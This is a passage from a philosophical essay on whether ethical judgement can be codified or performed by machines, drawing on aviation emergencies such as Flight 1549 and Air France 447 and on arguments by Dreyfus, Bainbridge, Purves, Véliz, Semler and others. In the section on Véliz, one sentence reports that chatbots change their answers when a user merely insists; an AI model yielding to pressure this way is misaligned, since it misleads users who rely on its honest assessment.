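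2. If there is one, list the actions that would deal with it.
3. Choose the action on the list that departs least from the rules.

The third step is manageable, and Ethan, the program that chose among landing sites, does something similar. It is harder to decide what counts as an emergency and which actions would deal with it, and the clause defines neither. After Hurricane Katrina, someone asked the FAA how the airline version applied to evacuating people and distributing supplies. That version also makes the pilot's opinion about what is necessary part of the rule, so a computer applying it would have to ask the pilot or assess what is necessary itself. The clause makes the rule longer but still leaves someone to work out what the situation requires. It is therefore not an effective method, because a person could not carry it out without insight.

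The first reading is also too strong. The drafters may have left a gap because they could not foresee every emergency, which doesn't show that no rule could fill it. Pilots' reports can help regulators write new rules, as the Überlingen investigation did. McDowell needs the stronger claim that new gaps will keep appearing however many rules are added. The clause also leaves the purpose of the rules unchanged, since a captain may break a rule for the sake of safety but not because she thinks something else matters more.

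### Three and a half minutes over New York

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 left New York's LaGuardia airport with 155 people on board. About two minutes later, at 2,800 feet, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of Canada geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. It came down in the Hudson River three and a half minutes after the collision, and everyone survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the flight in detail in its accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

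Captain Chesley Sullenberger took control and, within 17 seconds of the bird strike, called for the checklist for a double engine failure. Airbus had designed this three-page list for failures above 20,000 feet, because airliners spend most of their time at high altitude. One step gave 300 knots as the best speed for restarting the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The first officer, Jeffrey Skiles, spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them anyway. The NTSB later explained that the type of damage made a restart impossible, but that the crew could not have known this.

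The pilots completed about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water. However, about ten seconds after the strike, Sullenberger had already started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. The checklist put this step after two waits of 30 seconds each. According to the NTSB, the crew would not have reached it by following the list in order, and the aircraft would then have lost some of its protection against stalling.

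### Whether the aircraft could have reached a runway

Controllers offered Sullenberger runways at LaGuardia and at Teterboro in New Jersey, but he decided he could not reach either. He later said that turning back to LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice", because if he then found he could not reach the runway, he would have had nowhere else to land. The NTSB noted that a direct return would also have taken the aircraft across Manhattan and put people on the ground at risk.

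Investigators later asked pilots to attempt the return in a simulator. Fifteen of the runs produced usable results.

| Runway | Attempts | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 8 |

In all eight successful runs, the pilot turned towards the airport immediately. These pilots knew what was about to happen, whereas Sullenberger had to recognise the problem and consider his options. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in one attempt to reach runway 13, which failed. One run is very little evidence, but nearly half the attempts failed even though the pilots were prepared. The NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

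A computer wouldn't have needed 35 seconds and might have turned at once towards runway 13, which pilots reached in five of seven simulator attempts. To evaluate that choice, it would have had to predict that the engines would not recover, and compare the danger of falling short over the city with the danger of landing on water. The danger on water was considerable too. In separate simulator trials of water landings, only one of 12 attempts came close to the shallow angle assumed in the aircraft's certification.

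A computer would also have needed the river on its list of options. Garmin's Autoland compares runways, so it would not have considered the Hudson. Engineers could add rivers, but they would have to think of it beforehand and decide how much risk to people in the city they would accept to improve the passengers' chances.

### Longer checklists and useful ones

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a new checklist for double engine failures at low altitude. It also wanted guidelines for emergency checklists to address "gates", such as an instruction to skip to step 27 if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet. These proposals support the view that judgement in one emergency can become a rule for the next. But the NTSB also wanted airlines to give pilots more practice making decisions during such failures, and it cited NASA research acknowledging that nobody can write a checklist for every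 possible emergency.

Adding rules also makes a procedure take longer. In 2005 Airbus put the steps for landing on water into the engine-failure checklist so that crews would not have to switch between lists. This made the list longer, and the crew of Flight 1549 ran out of time before reaching those steps. In 1998 the crew of Swissair Flight 111 found a fire on board and started a checklist that would have taken 20 to 30 minutes, but the aircraft crashed after about 20 minutes.

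A complete set of rules may therefore be too long for people to apply when they need it. This is a problem for the codification claim but not the matching claim, because a computer can check thousands of conditions in a fraction of a second.

Airbus had programmed the computers on Flight 1549 with a fixed rule that warnings about hitting the ground took priority over warnings about low speed. That rule is usually sensible, but this crew was descending on purpose. Fifteen ground-proximity alerts sounded during the descent, and they probably suppressed the low-speed warning. The aircraft was flying more slowly than Sullenberger intended, which contributed to a hard landing and damage to the fuselage. As Dancy would expect, the closeness of the ground, which normally gives a pilot a strong reason to climb, did not give this crew one.

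Another automatic system helped Sullenberger in the last 50 feet. He pulled his sidestick all the way back, and the flight computers kept the aircraft from stalling.

### Too many instructions on Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of a Qantas Airbus A380, a few minutes after it left Singapore with 469 people on board. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigated, the aircraft remained controllable and the crew had time to think. The crew had difficulty because they received so many instructions.

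The A380 monitors its own systems and displays a procedure for each fault it detects. Dozens of messages appeared, and the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures. Five pilots were in the cockpit, because one captain was assessing the crew and another was supervising that assessment.

The pilots didn't follow all the instructions in the messages. Some procedures involved moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but the crew doubted the damaged fuel system was sound and decided against further transfers. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he had stopped concentrating on what had failed and asked what still worked. When the crew entered the faults into the landing-distance software, it gave no result. They removed the wet-runway settings because the runway was dry, and the software then predicted that they could stop with 100 metres to spare.

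The crew landed safely, but fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and one engine would not shut down. They had to choose between evacuating immediately and keeping everyone on board beside a fire risk. Emergency slides often cause injuries, and they would have put passengers on the ground near the fuel and the running engine. The crew kept everyone on board until firefighters and stairs arrived, and nobody was hurt.

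Each procedure on the screen dealt with one fault, and its designers could not have considered every combination of faults. The crew had to judge what each instruction would do to an aircraft that also had all the other faults. Air Facts Journal's *On automation and airmanship*, an essay by an airline pilot, describes airmanship as managing uncertainty. It borrows the French philosopher Edgar Morin's distinction between a program, which is a fixed sequence of actions that gets stuck when conditions change, and a strategy, which changes as new information arrives. The Qantas crew clearly had a strategy in this sense. But some computer programs also have one, such as the F-16's collision-avoidance system, which keeps recalculating as the aircraft moves.

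### Five stages of skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer and applied mathematician, thought that skill of this kind eventually leaves rules behind. They set out a five-stage account in a 1980 report for research funded by the US Air Force, drawing on pilots, chess players and people learning languages. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) has the best-known version:

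1. A *novice* follows fixed rules about features that anyone can recognise, such as the reading on a dial.
2. An *advanced beginner* also uses cues learned from experience, such as the sound of an engine.
3. A *competent* performer chooses a plan, which determines which facts to attend to.
4. A *proficient* performer sees immediately what matters but still has to work out what to do.
5. An *expert* usually sees what to do as well, without applying rules.

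The Dreyfus brothers give the example of Air Force instructors who taught trainees to look at their instruments in a fixed order. The instructors believed that they followed this order themselves, but when researchers tracked their eye movements, they found that the instructors varied the order with the situation. The brothers concluded that such rules help beginners but do not describe what experts do.

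The example is good evidence that experts can be wrong about how they do things. Their eye movements did not follow the pattern that the instructors taught, but they may have followed another.

The two emergencies only partly fit the account. Sullenberger said that he and Skiles had to work almost intuitively because they had so little time to talk. Yet he could also list what he would have needed to be sure of before choosing a runway, including that he could line up with it, stop on it and touch down gently enough to avoid a fire. The highly experienced Qantas pilots spent most of an hour discussing procedures. The Dreyfus brothers accepted that experts deliberate when they have time, so this does not refute them, but it limits the claim that experts simply see what to do. That claim is most plausible for familiar situations, which neither crew faced. US Airways had trained its pilots for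 a double engine failure at 25,000 feet, in an exercise where at least one engine always restarted.

The account was also part of the brothers' case against artificial intelligence, which in 1986 relied heavily on handwritten rules. Systems that learn have since weakened that case. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone that had learned to fly mostly in simulation, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. No engineer wrote a rule telling it when to begin each turn. Swift had trained for only one course, so its wins are not evidence of general airmanship. But flying that course, like recognising a face, is a skill that a machine can learn without anyone stating the rules. The Dreyfus account therefore counts at most against codification, not against matching.

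### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable speed readings, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was resting. The loss of data also switched off the computers' protection against stalling.

The BEA, the French accident investigator, found in its 2012 final report that the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, and he kept pulling back for most of the descent. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognised the stall, even after the captain returned. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. Sullenberger had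 also pulled his stick back, but his aircraft's stall protection was still working.

The sensors gave false readings for less than a minute. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable speeds, but the crew did not use it. If they had followed it, or had just held the aircraft level, they would probably have survived. All three crews were free to depart from procedure in an emergency, but this crew needed to follow it.

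The automation made it harder to judge the situation correctly. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed rose enough to restart the warning. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

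### Keeping judgement in reserve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people may cope badly when they have to take back control from an automated system. She pointed out that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator then has to watch a machine that hardly ever fails and take over when it does.

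Bainbridge gave several reasons why it is difficult for an operator to take over from an automatic system. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who has just taken over also lacks the detailed understanding of the situation that comes from having been in control. Emergencies are likely to need unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled than an ordinary operator. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

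Air France 447 fits her argument well. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. But lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation, because other crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely.

Airlines and manufacturers have considered leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. In June 2025, EASA published the conclusions of a study it had commissioned on the idea. The researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with present cockpits, such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. They were concerned about fatigue, a lone pilot falling ill, and the time a pilot needs to become fully alert after waking. A lone pilot also has nobody to notice a mistake. On Flight 1549, Skiles worked through the checklist while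 Sullenberger flew and looked for somewhere to land. Air France 447 crashed with three pilots aboard, so extra pilots don't guarantee safety, but the accident is not evidence that one pilot would be enough.

Bainbridge's argument also applies to ethical judgement. Suppose a triage nurse spends ten years approving a program's recommendations, almost all of them sensible. When a case comes up that the program can't handle, the hospital will rely on her judgement, but she will have had little recent practice making such decisions herself. The program will also be harder to test or retrain, because the hospital will have fewer independent verdicts from experienced nurses.

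### How far flying resembles ethics

Aristotle compared acting well to medicine and navigation, because all three require people to consider what suits the occasion. The comparison fits much of what these crews did. They had to notice which facts mattered, recognise when a sensible rule no longer served its purpose, and act before they could be certain. The pilots could give reasons for their good decisions that other pilots could assess, so those decisions were not arbitrary.

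A pilot's decisions are easier to judge because pilots and passengers usually share one goal. Everyone on Flight 1549 wanted to survive, so Sullenberger, unlike a nurse with one ventilator and two patients, did not have to decide whose interests came first among the people on board.

The shared goal does not extend to everyone a flight affects. In January 2020, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 777 returning to Los Angeles with engine trouble dumped fuel at low altitude to lighten the aircraft for landing. The fuel fell on several schools, and dozens of people needed treatment for irritation. The emergency clause for airlines lets a captain depart from the rules "in the interests of safety". It does not specify how to weigh the safety of passengers against that of people below, so the captain's decision about flying is also a difficult ethical judgement.

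Pilots also get more reliable feedback on their judgement than people making ethical decisions do. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, argued that it is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and people have had the chance to learn it. A pilot who raises the nose too late feels the aircraft hit the runway, and can do better next time. A doctor who wrongly overrides a patient's refusal may see him recover and thank her, and become more confident in a bad habit. The Dreyfus brothers extended their five stages to ethics in 1990, but people learn less reliably from experience alone in ethics than in flying.

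Aristotle separated skill from practical wisdom, observing that a deliberate mistake counts against a person's practical wisdom but need not count against their skill. An instructor who lands badly to show a student what to avoid is still a good pilot, but someone who is deliberately unfair to a patient does not show good ethical judgement, however well she understands what fairness requires.

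## Whether giving the right answers is enough for judging

If Aristotle was right, practical wisdom depends partly on what a person wants, and good results alone do not prove that someone has it. A machine might then give the right verdict every time and still lack something a good judge has.

Suppose that whenever two patients need a hospital's last ventilator, its triage program names the one a good judge would choose, and the staff know it always will. The matching claim is then true on this ward. The constitution claim, that judging is nothing more than carrying out the right procedure, is still open, because some philosophers would deny that this program makes ethical judgements at all.

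### A table that is always right

The program might be just an enormous table of a wise judge's verdicts. If right answers were enough for judging, looking up a verdict in this table would count as judging, which hardly anyone believes. The judge made the judgements when she filled in the table, and the program only finds them. The American philosopher Ned Block used a similar example in 1981 to argue that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation because its programmers had stored a reply to everything anyone might say.

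Defenders of the constitution claim can accept this, because they say that judging requires the *right* procedure, and looking up a stored verdict may be the wrong one. They still have to explain what the right procedure must do, while their critics need to identify something that every procedure would leave out.

### Two arguments about autonomous weapons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for objections to autonomous weapons that would hold however good the technology became. Their first argument runs like this:

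1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement.
2. People cannot codify it, as McDowell and Dancy argued.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The first premise is doubtful, because machines can learn from cases without anyone stating the principles. John Danaher makes this objection on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, and adds that engineers might one day simulate a whole human brain. But Purves and colleagues also consider what a judge may need besides principles, such as consciousness, practical wisdom or the ability to reach a reflective equilibrium between principles and intuitions. They do not choose between these, because they think no computer could have any of them. Danaher finds this too confident, since claims about what AI can never do have often turned out false.

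The second argument allows the machine all its right answers:

1. Anyone who makes life-and-death decisions in war should make them for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent needs attitudes such as beliefs and desires, or must take some fact to count in favour of the act.
3. A machine has no such attitudes.
4. So a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even if it attacks only legitimate targets.
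5. So there is a moral objection to letting a machine make these decisions.

Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer factual mistakes (such as misidentifying a target) and fewer practical ones (such as firing too late) than soldiers do. Danaher imagines a decent soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time, and asks whether we should really prefer the soldier. Purves and colleagues reply that their objection always counts against the machine but that other considerations can outweigh it. For example, a landmine that could distinguish soldiers from civilians would, unlike an ordinary landmine, choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. They still think it would be an improvement in one important respect, because it would spare civilians.

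### Right acts from bad motives

To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues describe a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins a just war for the chance to kill its members, but obeys every rule about whom he may attack. Most people would find something badly wrong here, although a good soldier might have fired all the same shots.

It is less clear that his bad motive makes the acts themselves wrong. Kant describes a shopkeeper who gives everyone the correct change because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper deserves no moral credit, but his customers get what he owes them. The American philosopher Michael Slote held that an act is right only if it comes from a good motive. Oddly, this means that a nurse who acts entirely from spite would be wrong to give the ventilator to either patient, even the one who should have it.

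The racist soldier troubles us partly because we can't rely on him. He behaves well only while the rules happen to permit what he wants, and he may behave very differently once the war is over. That worry doesn't apply to a machine that never makes a mistake, and the machine doesn't hate anybody. The paper's sociopathic soldier, who is unmoved by moral considerations, is a closer comparison. Purves and colleagues think it would be wrong to adopt a policy of fighting wars with such people, even if an army cannot screen out every one. This example is less persuasive, because a family living near the battlefield would have good reason to prefer a sociopath who never hit a civilian to a decent soldier who sometimes did.

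These cases also show that acting for the right reasons is different from judging correctly. A spiteful nurse may know which patient should have the ventilator, but give it to that patient only because she dislikes the other one. Her ethical judgement is sound, but her motive for acting on it is bad. So a machine's inability to act for the *right* reasons would not prove that it cannot judge. The second and third premises are more relevant, because a machine that can't take anything as a reason would not be judging at all.

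### Whether the argument also condemns driverless cars

Purves and colleagues wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that would not also count against driverless cars. They hoped they had found one, but admitted that any sound objection to the weapons might unavoidably apply to other autonomous machines. They thought driverless cars would save lives by making fewer factual and practical mistakes. At the time, Google's cars had reportedly driven more than 700,000 miles without an accident. Purves and colleagues would have expected a human driver to have about two and a half accidents over that distance.

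A driverless car's motive for stopping at a red light doesn't matter. But if its brakes fail and it has to steer towards either a cyclist or a queue at a bus stop, it makes a life-and-death decision without acting for any reason, just as the weapon does. If the objection applies to the weapon, it also applies to the car in this case.

If we still allow the car because such choices are rare and safer driving prevents many deaths, we should also allow a weapon that spared enough civilians. The two machines differ in how often they make these choices and how many lives they save, and both can change as technology improves. Purves and colleagues can insist that their objection still holds even when something outweighs it, but the objection alone does not distinguish weapons from cars.

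### Deciding, choosing and reckoning

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the Eliza program, was dismayed when people confided in it and some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he distinguished deciding, a kind of calculation that people can program a computer to do, from choosing, which takes judgement that draws on emotions and the experience of living a human life.

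Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions, and that some of these might be correct. He still thought people should not give computers such tasks, because the machines would always decide on a basis that no human being should accept. His objection would apply even to a triage program that always gave the right answer.

His objection is plausible when someone needs another person to understand her, as a psychiatric patient does, but it is too sweeping as a general rule. New York's lottery for tied patients doesn't require understanding anyone, but people can reasonably accept it because it gives both patients the same chance.

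The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar line in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He called what present systems do "reckoning", a term that covers learned pattern recognition as well as arithmetic. Judgement, in his sense, is careful thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsibility to the world. A nurse who discovers someone has swapped two patients' charts is horrified because she was trying to help the patients, not process the charts. Smith thought today's systems don't distinguish the world from their representations of it, because nothing matters to them. He did not rule out that a future machine could.

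Programmers can add a check for swapped charts, and a program that never made mistakes would have to catch every swap. If caring about the patients affects what a nurse does, the perfect program will do the same things. If it doesn't, Smith needs to explain what the program lacks.

### Moral zombies

One objection is that a program can give the right answers but feel nothing. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one, but has no conscious experience. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could give to charity or betray a friend, but it would feel no pleasure in saving a life or guilt about ending one. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble zombies in some of the jobs they do.

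Her argument is roughly this:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To act for a moral reason, an agent has to value something.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms, as far as anyone can tell, feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz illustrates the second step with a robot that sees someone struggling with heavy shopping and offers to carry it. She argues that the person's difficulty is an instruction for the robot rather than a reason, because the robot doesn't know what aching arms feel like and has no desire to relieve them. Its "values" are at most items on a list with numbers beside them. She therefore rejects Moor's distinction between explicit ethical agents, which can work out what to do, and full ethical agents, which are also conscious, as she thinks nothing could be an explicit agent without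 also being a full one.

Véliz also says that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only program it differently. This was a fair description of most software in 2021, but chatbots now often change their answers when someone points out a consideration they had missed. They also change them when someone merely insists, so a changed answer alone doesn't show that they have recognised a reason. Still, her argument now depends more on its third step, the claim that valuing requires feeling.

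That step is hard to test, because every moral agent that we know of can feel. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody thinks this excuses them from the duty not to hurt others. They know that injuries make other people suffer and can take this into account. Their case counts against Véliz's claim that understanding what it means to inflict pain requires having felt pain, if she means physical pain. It does not refute the broader claim, because these people still feel grief, fear and disappointment.

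### The Vatican's position

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note by two Vatican departments, bases its view of AI on what a human being is. It observes that engineers use "intelligence" in a functional sense, for the ability to produce suitable responses by any means. Human intelligence, it says, belongs to the whole person, who is a unity of body and soul. Following Thomas Aquinas, the note describes this intelligence as working through both *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning. Both develop through bodily life and relationships, and people can learn from an illness or a reconciliation in ways that no device working only with data can match. The note therefore concludes that AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

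The note holds that, of humans and machines, only humans are truly moral agents, meaning that they make decisions freely, accept the consequences and follow a conscience that calls them to do good and avoid evil. It quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities using fixed criteria or statistics, whereas human beings can also decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum used "choose" and "decide" the other way round, but made much the same distinction.

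The note says once that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which sounds like a description of today's technology. Its claim about moral agency has no such qualification, and better technology would not affect it. Someone who does not share the Church's view of the soul could agree that thinking is more than producing suitable responses, but would need another reason to believe that only human beings can do whatever else thinking involves.

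The Vatican also warns that if people equate human intelligence with AI too closely, they may start to value each other for the work they can do. An unconscious patient is not judging anything, yet has the same dignity as anyone else. This is a good reason not to define a person by what he or she can do, but it leaves open whether a machine could judge, since dignity does not depend on judging.

### The functionalist answer

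Functionalists think a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays. For example, a nurse reads on a chart that a patient is allergic to penicillin and comes to believe it. Because she wants to keep him safe, this belief leads her to pick another drug. On the functionalist view, a machine with a state that plays the same role has the same belief. The robot with the shopping can then act for a reason, because it represents the person as struggling and has the goal of helping, and together these produce the offer. If functionalists are right, the third premise of Purves and colleagues' second argument is false.

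Functionalism also explains why looking up an answer in the table of verdicts isn't judging. Nothing in the table plays the role of a belief about the patient or a wish to save lives, so a program that only looks up the answer has neither. A functionalist can therefore deny that right answers are enough for judging and still hold that some machine could judge.

The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough by itself to produce understanding. He imagined sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. People outside would think that someone in the room understood Chinese, but he would only be matching shapes. The clerk who applies the New York protocol without knowing that the figures stand for dying people is in a similar position. A common reply is that understanding might belong to the whole system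 of person, book and room, just as a person can understand Chinese although no single brain cell does. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

Searle accepted that people are machines of a kind, and that an artificial machine with the right causes inside it might also think. He denied only that running the right program is enough for thinking, which nearly amounts to denying the constitution claim.

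### Responding to reasons without consciousness

In another reply, *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) examines four of the usual requirements for moral agency and asks whether each needs consciousness.

The first is intentional action, which requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything.

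The second is moral concepts. A being that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain, but it could know that people try to avoid pain, how pain affects their behaviour and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations.

The third is responsiveness to moral reasons. An agent has to notice that a bystander will get hurt if it takes the quick way home, count this against that route, and be able to change its decision as a result. People often do this with feeling, but feelings can also mislead them, so Semler doubts that feeling is essential.

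Understanding is the fourth and hardest. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, such as explaining in your own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these obviously requires feeling. Semler adds that people understand many wrongs they have not experienced. For example, we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though no one knows what it is like to be one.

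Véliz answers this last point by saying that we need not have felt every kind of pain, but we need some experience of pleasure and pain to extend to other cases. Semler is suspicious of this extension, because someone who has only been ordinarily sad would be wrong to claim on that basis that she understands depression. Semler asks why a small amount of experience should be decisive when it tells us so little about other lives. But she admits that everyone in her examples is conscious, and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof to the other side.

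Semler's argument is strongest on noticing and weighing reasons, where feeling seems to be one source of information among others. It is weaker on caring. She says that an agent without feelings could still want other people to do well, but Véliz would call this "want" another item on the list. Semler's answer depends on accepting something like the functionalist account of desire.

Even if Semler's argument succeeded completely, it would not establish the constitution claim. She argues that feelings are unnecessary, whereas the constitution claim is that computation is sufficient. Her imaginary agent need not follow any algorithm, and she replies to Purves and colleagues that if moral judgement resists codification, this is a problem about how engineers program machines, not about consciousness.

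### Why today's machines may still fail

Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness from the way people recognise moral agents. We are good at telling who is a moral agent, although we cannot check whether anyone else is conscious. If we can apply the concept without knowing whether someone is conscious, consciousness is presumably not part of it.

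Gudmunsen considers two objections. The first is that we may know that other people are conscious. The second is that a concept can have a condition that people find hard to check. For example, people could recognise gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew which atoms it was made of, but a metal made of other atoms was never gold. Gudmunsen replies by restricting the argument to non-humans, whose consciousness is far less certain. This answers the first objection fairly well. The second still has some force, because the features people use to identify moral agents may only be signs of something deeper.

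Gudmunsen holds that a moral agent must have intentions, respond to moral reasons and be autonomous. On this account, machines can have intentions because intentions are functional states. Gudmunsen compares machines with companies, which people commonly describe as intending things. Semler notes that companies contain conscious people, which weakens the comparison.

Existing machines fail because they can't meet the other two conditions together. Many rely on *moral deference*, taking moral verdicts from someone else. A man who always asks a wise friend what to do, and then does it, may never act wrongly, but his friend does the judging. A triage program that learned everything from the hospital's best nurse seems similar. Gudmunsen also thinks designed systems are generally not autonomous, and suggests that artificial agents would have to evolve their own values.

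This standard may be too strict, since people also start with values they got from others and only later reject some of them. It is more useful to ask whether a machine can do the same. The perfect triage program never needs to, because by assumption its verdicts are already right, so we would have to look at how it works to find out whether it could.

### Who answers for the verdict

Real machines make mistakes. If a weapon that nobody controls kills a civilian, perhaps neither its commander nor its programmers could have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a *responsibility gap*. Three years later Robert Sparrow used the idea to argue that deploying such weapons would be wrong, because no one could fairly take the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that traditional accounts of responsibility describe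 people whose actions have direct, well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this.

One way to close the gap is to make the machine answerable. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a military robot able to tell friend from foe should also be able to interpret blame and respond to it appropriately. That might make the robot behave better next time, but it would be little comfort to a bereaved family, who may want somebody to feel remorse.

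The Vatican instead holds that people who use AI for a task and follow its results are responsible for the power they have delegated, and that developers, owners and overseers share that responsibility. This is more convincing, because choosing to rely on a machine is itself an act. A hospital that uses a program on a children's ward without first testing it on children cannot excuse a death by saying that nobody made the decision.

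The responsibility gap is therefore mainly an argument about delegating. Someone can be responsible for a verdict that nobody reached by judging. When New York's lottery breaks a tie, nobody judges that the winner has the better claim, but the task force that chose a lottery must answer for that choice. Conversely, a nurse who forms an opinion about a case on another ward and never mentions it has made an ethical judgement, but nobody will hold her responsible for it.

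Responsibility does bear on judging in one way, because answering for a verdict can also mean giving the reasons for it. Suppose a dead man's daughter asks why the other patient got the ventilator. If she is told that the program is never wrong, she has excellent evidence that the verdict was right, but she still doesn't know what made it right. If the staff cannot explain that and the program provides no explanation, nobody in the hospital understands the decision, even though it was correct. Weizenbaum feared something like this in 1976, when he warned that people already depended on programs whose rules nobody knew any longer.

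People also leave moral decisions to other people. In Practical Ethics' *Would you hand over a moral decision to a machine?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says that he deliberately defers to people who know more than he does about subjects such as diet and fair trade, and checks their reasoning from time to time. He is more wary of machines, even ones that would do better than a person 99.99% of the time, because there may be no natural limit to how bad their rare mistakes are. For example, two simple pricing programs once raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million.

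A machine that never erred would remove this worry, but Purves and colleagues suggest that if a machine could be an excellent moral agent, we might have a duty to hand over all our moral decisions to it. They note that some philosophers think even enormous benefits couldn't outweigh the loss of personal autonomy. That would be a reason to keep making our own decisions even if the machine's judgement were genuine. Semler makes a related point about robot judges in court. Denying that the robot is a moral agent may not be enough to justify a ban, so anyone who wants one has to explain why this particular decision needs a conscious judge.

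### Whether people would accept the machine's verdict

In 1950 Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too unclear, with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. In 2008 the British computer scientist Blay Whitby proposed a similar replacement in ethics, asking under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement made by a machine.

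Whitby thought such circumstances clearly existed, since programs were already giving advice on patient care and on who was entitled to social benefits. He did not think this made the practice desirable. Programs can reflect their designers' prejudices, though people tend to regard computers as logical and unprejudiced. He also pointed out that people seldom choose freely which moral judgements to accept, because authority, religion and other people's expectations limit their choices. A benefits claimant may accept a program's decision only because she has no way to appeal.

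EASA's survey of aviation professionals found that acceptance also varies with the task. People may welcome a chatbot's advice about a quarrel but refuse to let it sentence a criminal. Hidalgo's *How Humans Judge Machines* reports experiments in which 5,904 people were randomly assigned to judge the actions of either a human or a machine. He concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, someone may accept a machine's verdict because it leads to a good result, without supposing that the machine intended anything.

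Whitby's question is easier to investigate than the one it replaces, and it may be more urgent for a hospital or a regulator. But its answer depends on the people who accept or refuse the verdict, whereas the constitution claim is about what happens in the person or system that reaches it. Patients could agree to abide by the New York lottery without believing that it had judged their case. Refusal doesn't prove that someone is unable to judge, either. English law barred women from serving on ordinary juries until 1919, although they were just as able to judge a case before the law changed.
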